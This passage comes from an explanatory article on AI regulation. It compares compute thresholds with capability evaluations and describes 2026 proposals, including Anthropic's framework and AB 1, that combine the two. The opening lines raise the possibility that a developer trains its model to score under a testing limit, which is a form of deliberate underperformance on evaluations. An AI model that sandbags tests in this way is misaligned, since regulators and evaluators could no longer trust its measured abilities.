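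Tests also come later than a compute count. A developer with a commercial reason to stay below the limit could train its model to score under it, much as Nvidia designed its chips for China to stay just under the export rule's limits.

Officials have also found it hard to say what level of ability should count as dangerous. Goodman and colleagues asked specialists how much computing each military application needed. The answers gave the supercomputer threshold a much better basis than a trend line would have, but they soon became outdated.

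Most of the proposals of 2026 therefore combine measures. Anthropic's framework uses compute and company size to decide whom the law covers, then has independent evaluators assess the danger. AB 1 pairs its lower compute threshold with evaluators who work inside the companies. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the error matters less because testing can show that the model is harmless. But the evaluators would not catch a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover. At the threefold rate, a developer with $6 million could now train the kind of model that cost $175 million in 2023, and neither proposal would require anyone to evaluate it.
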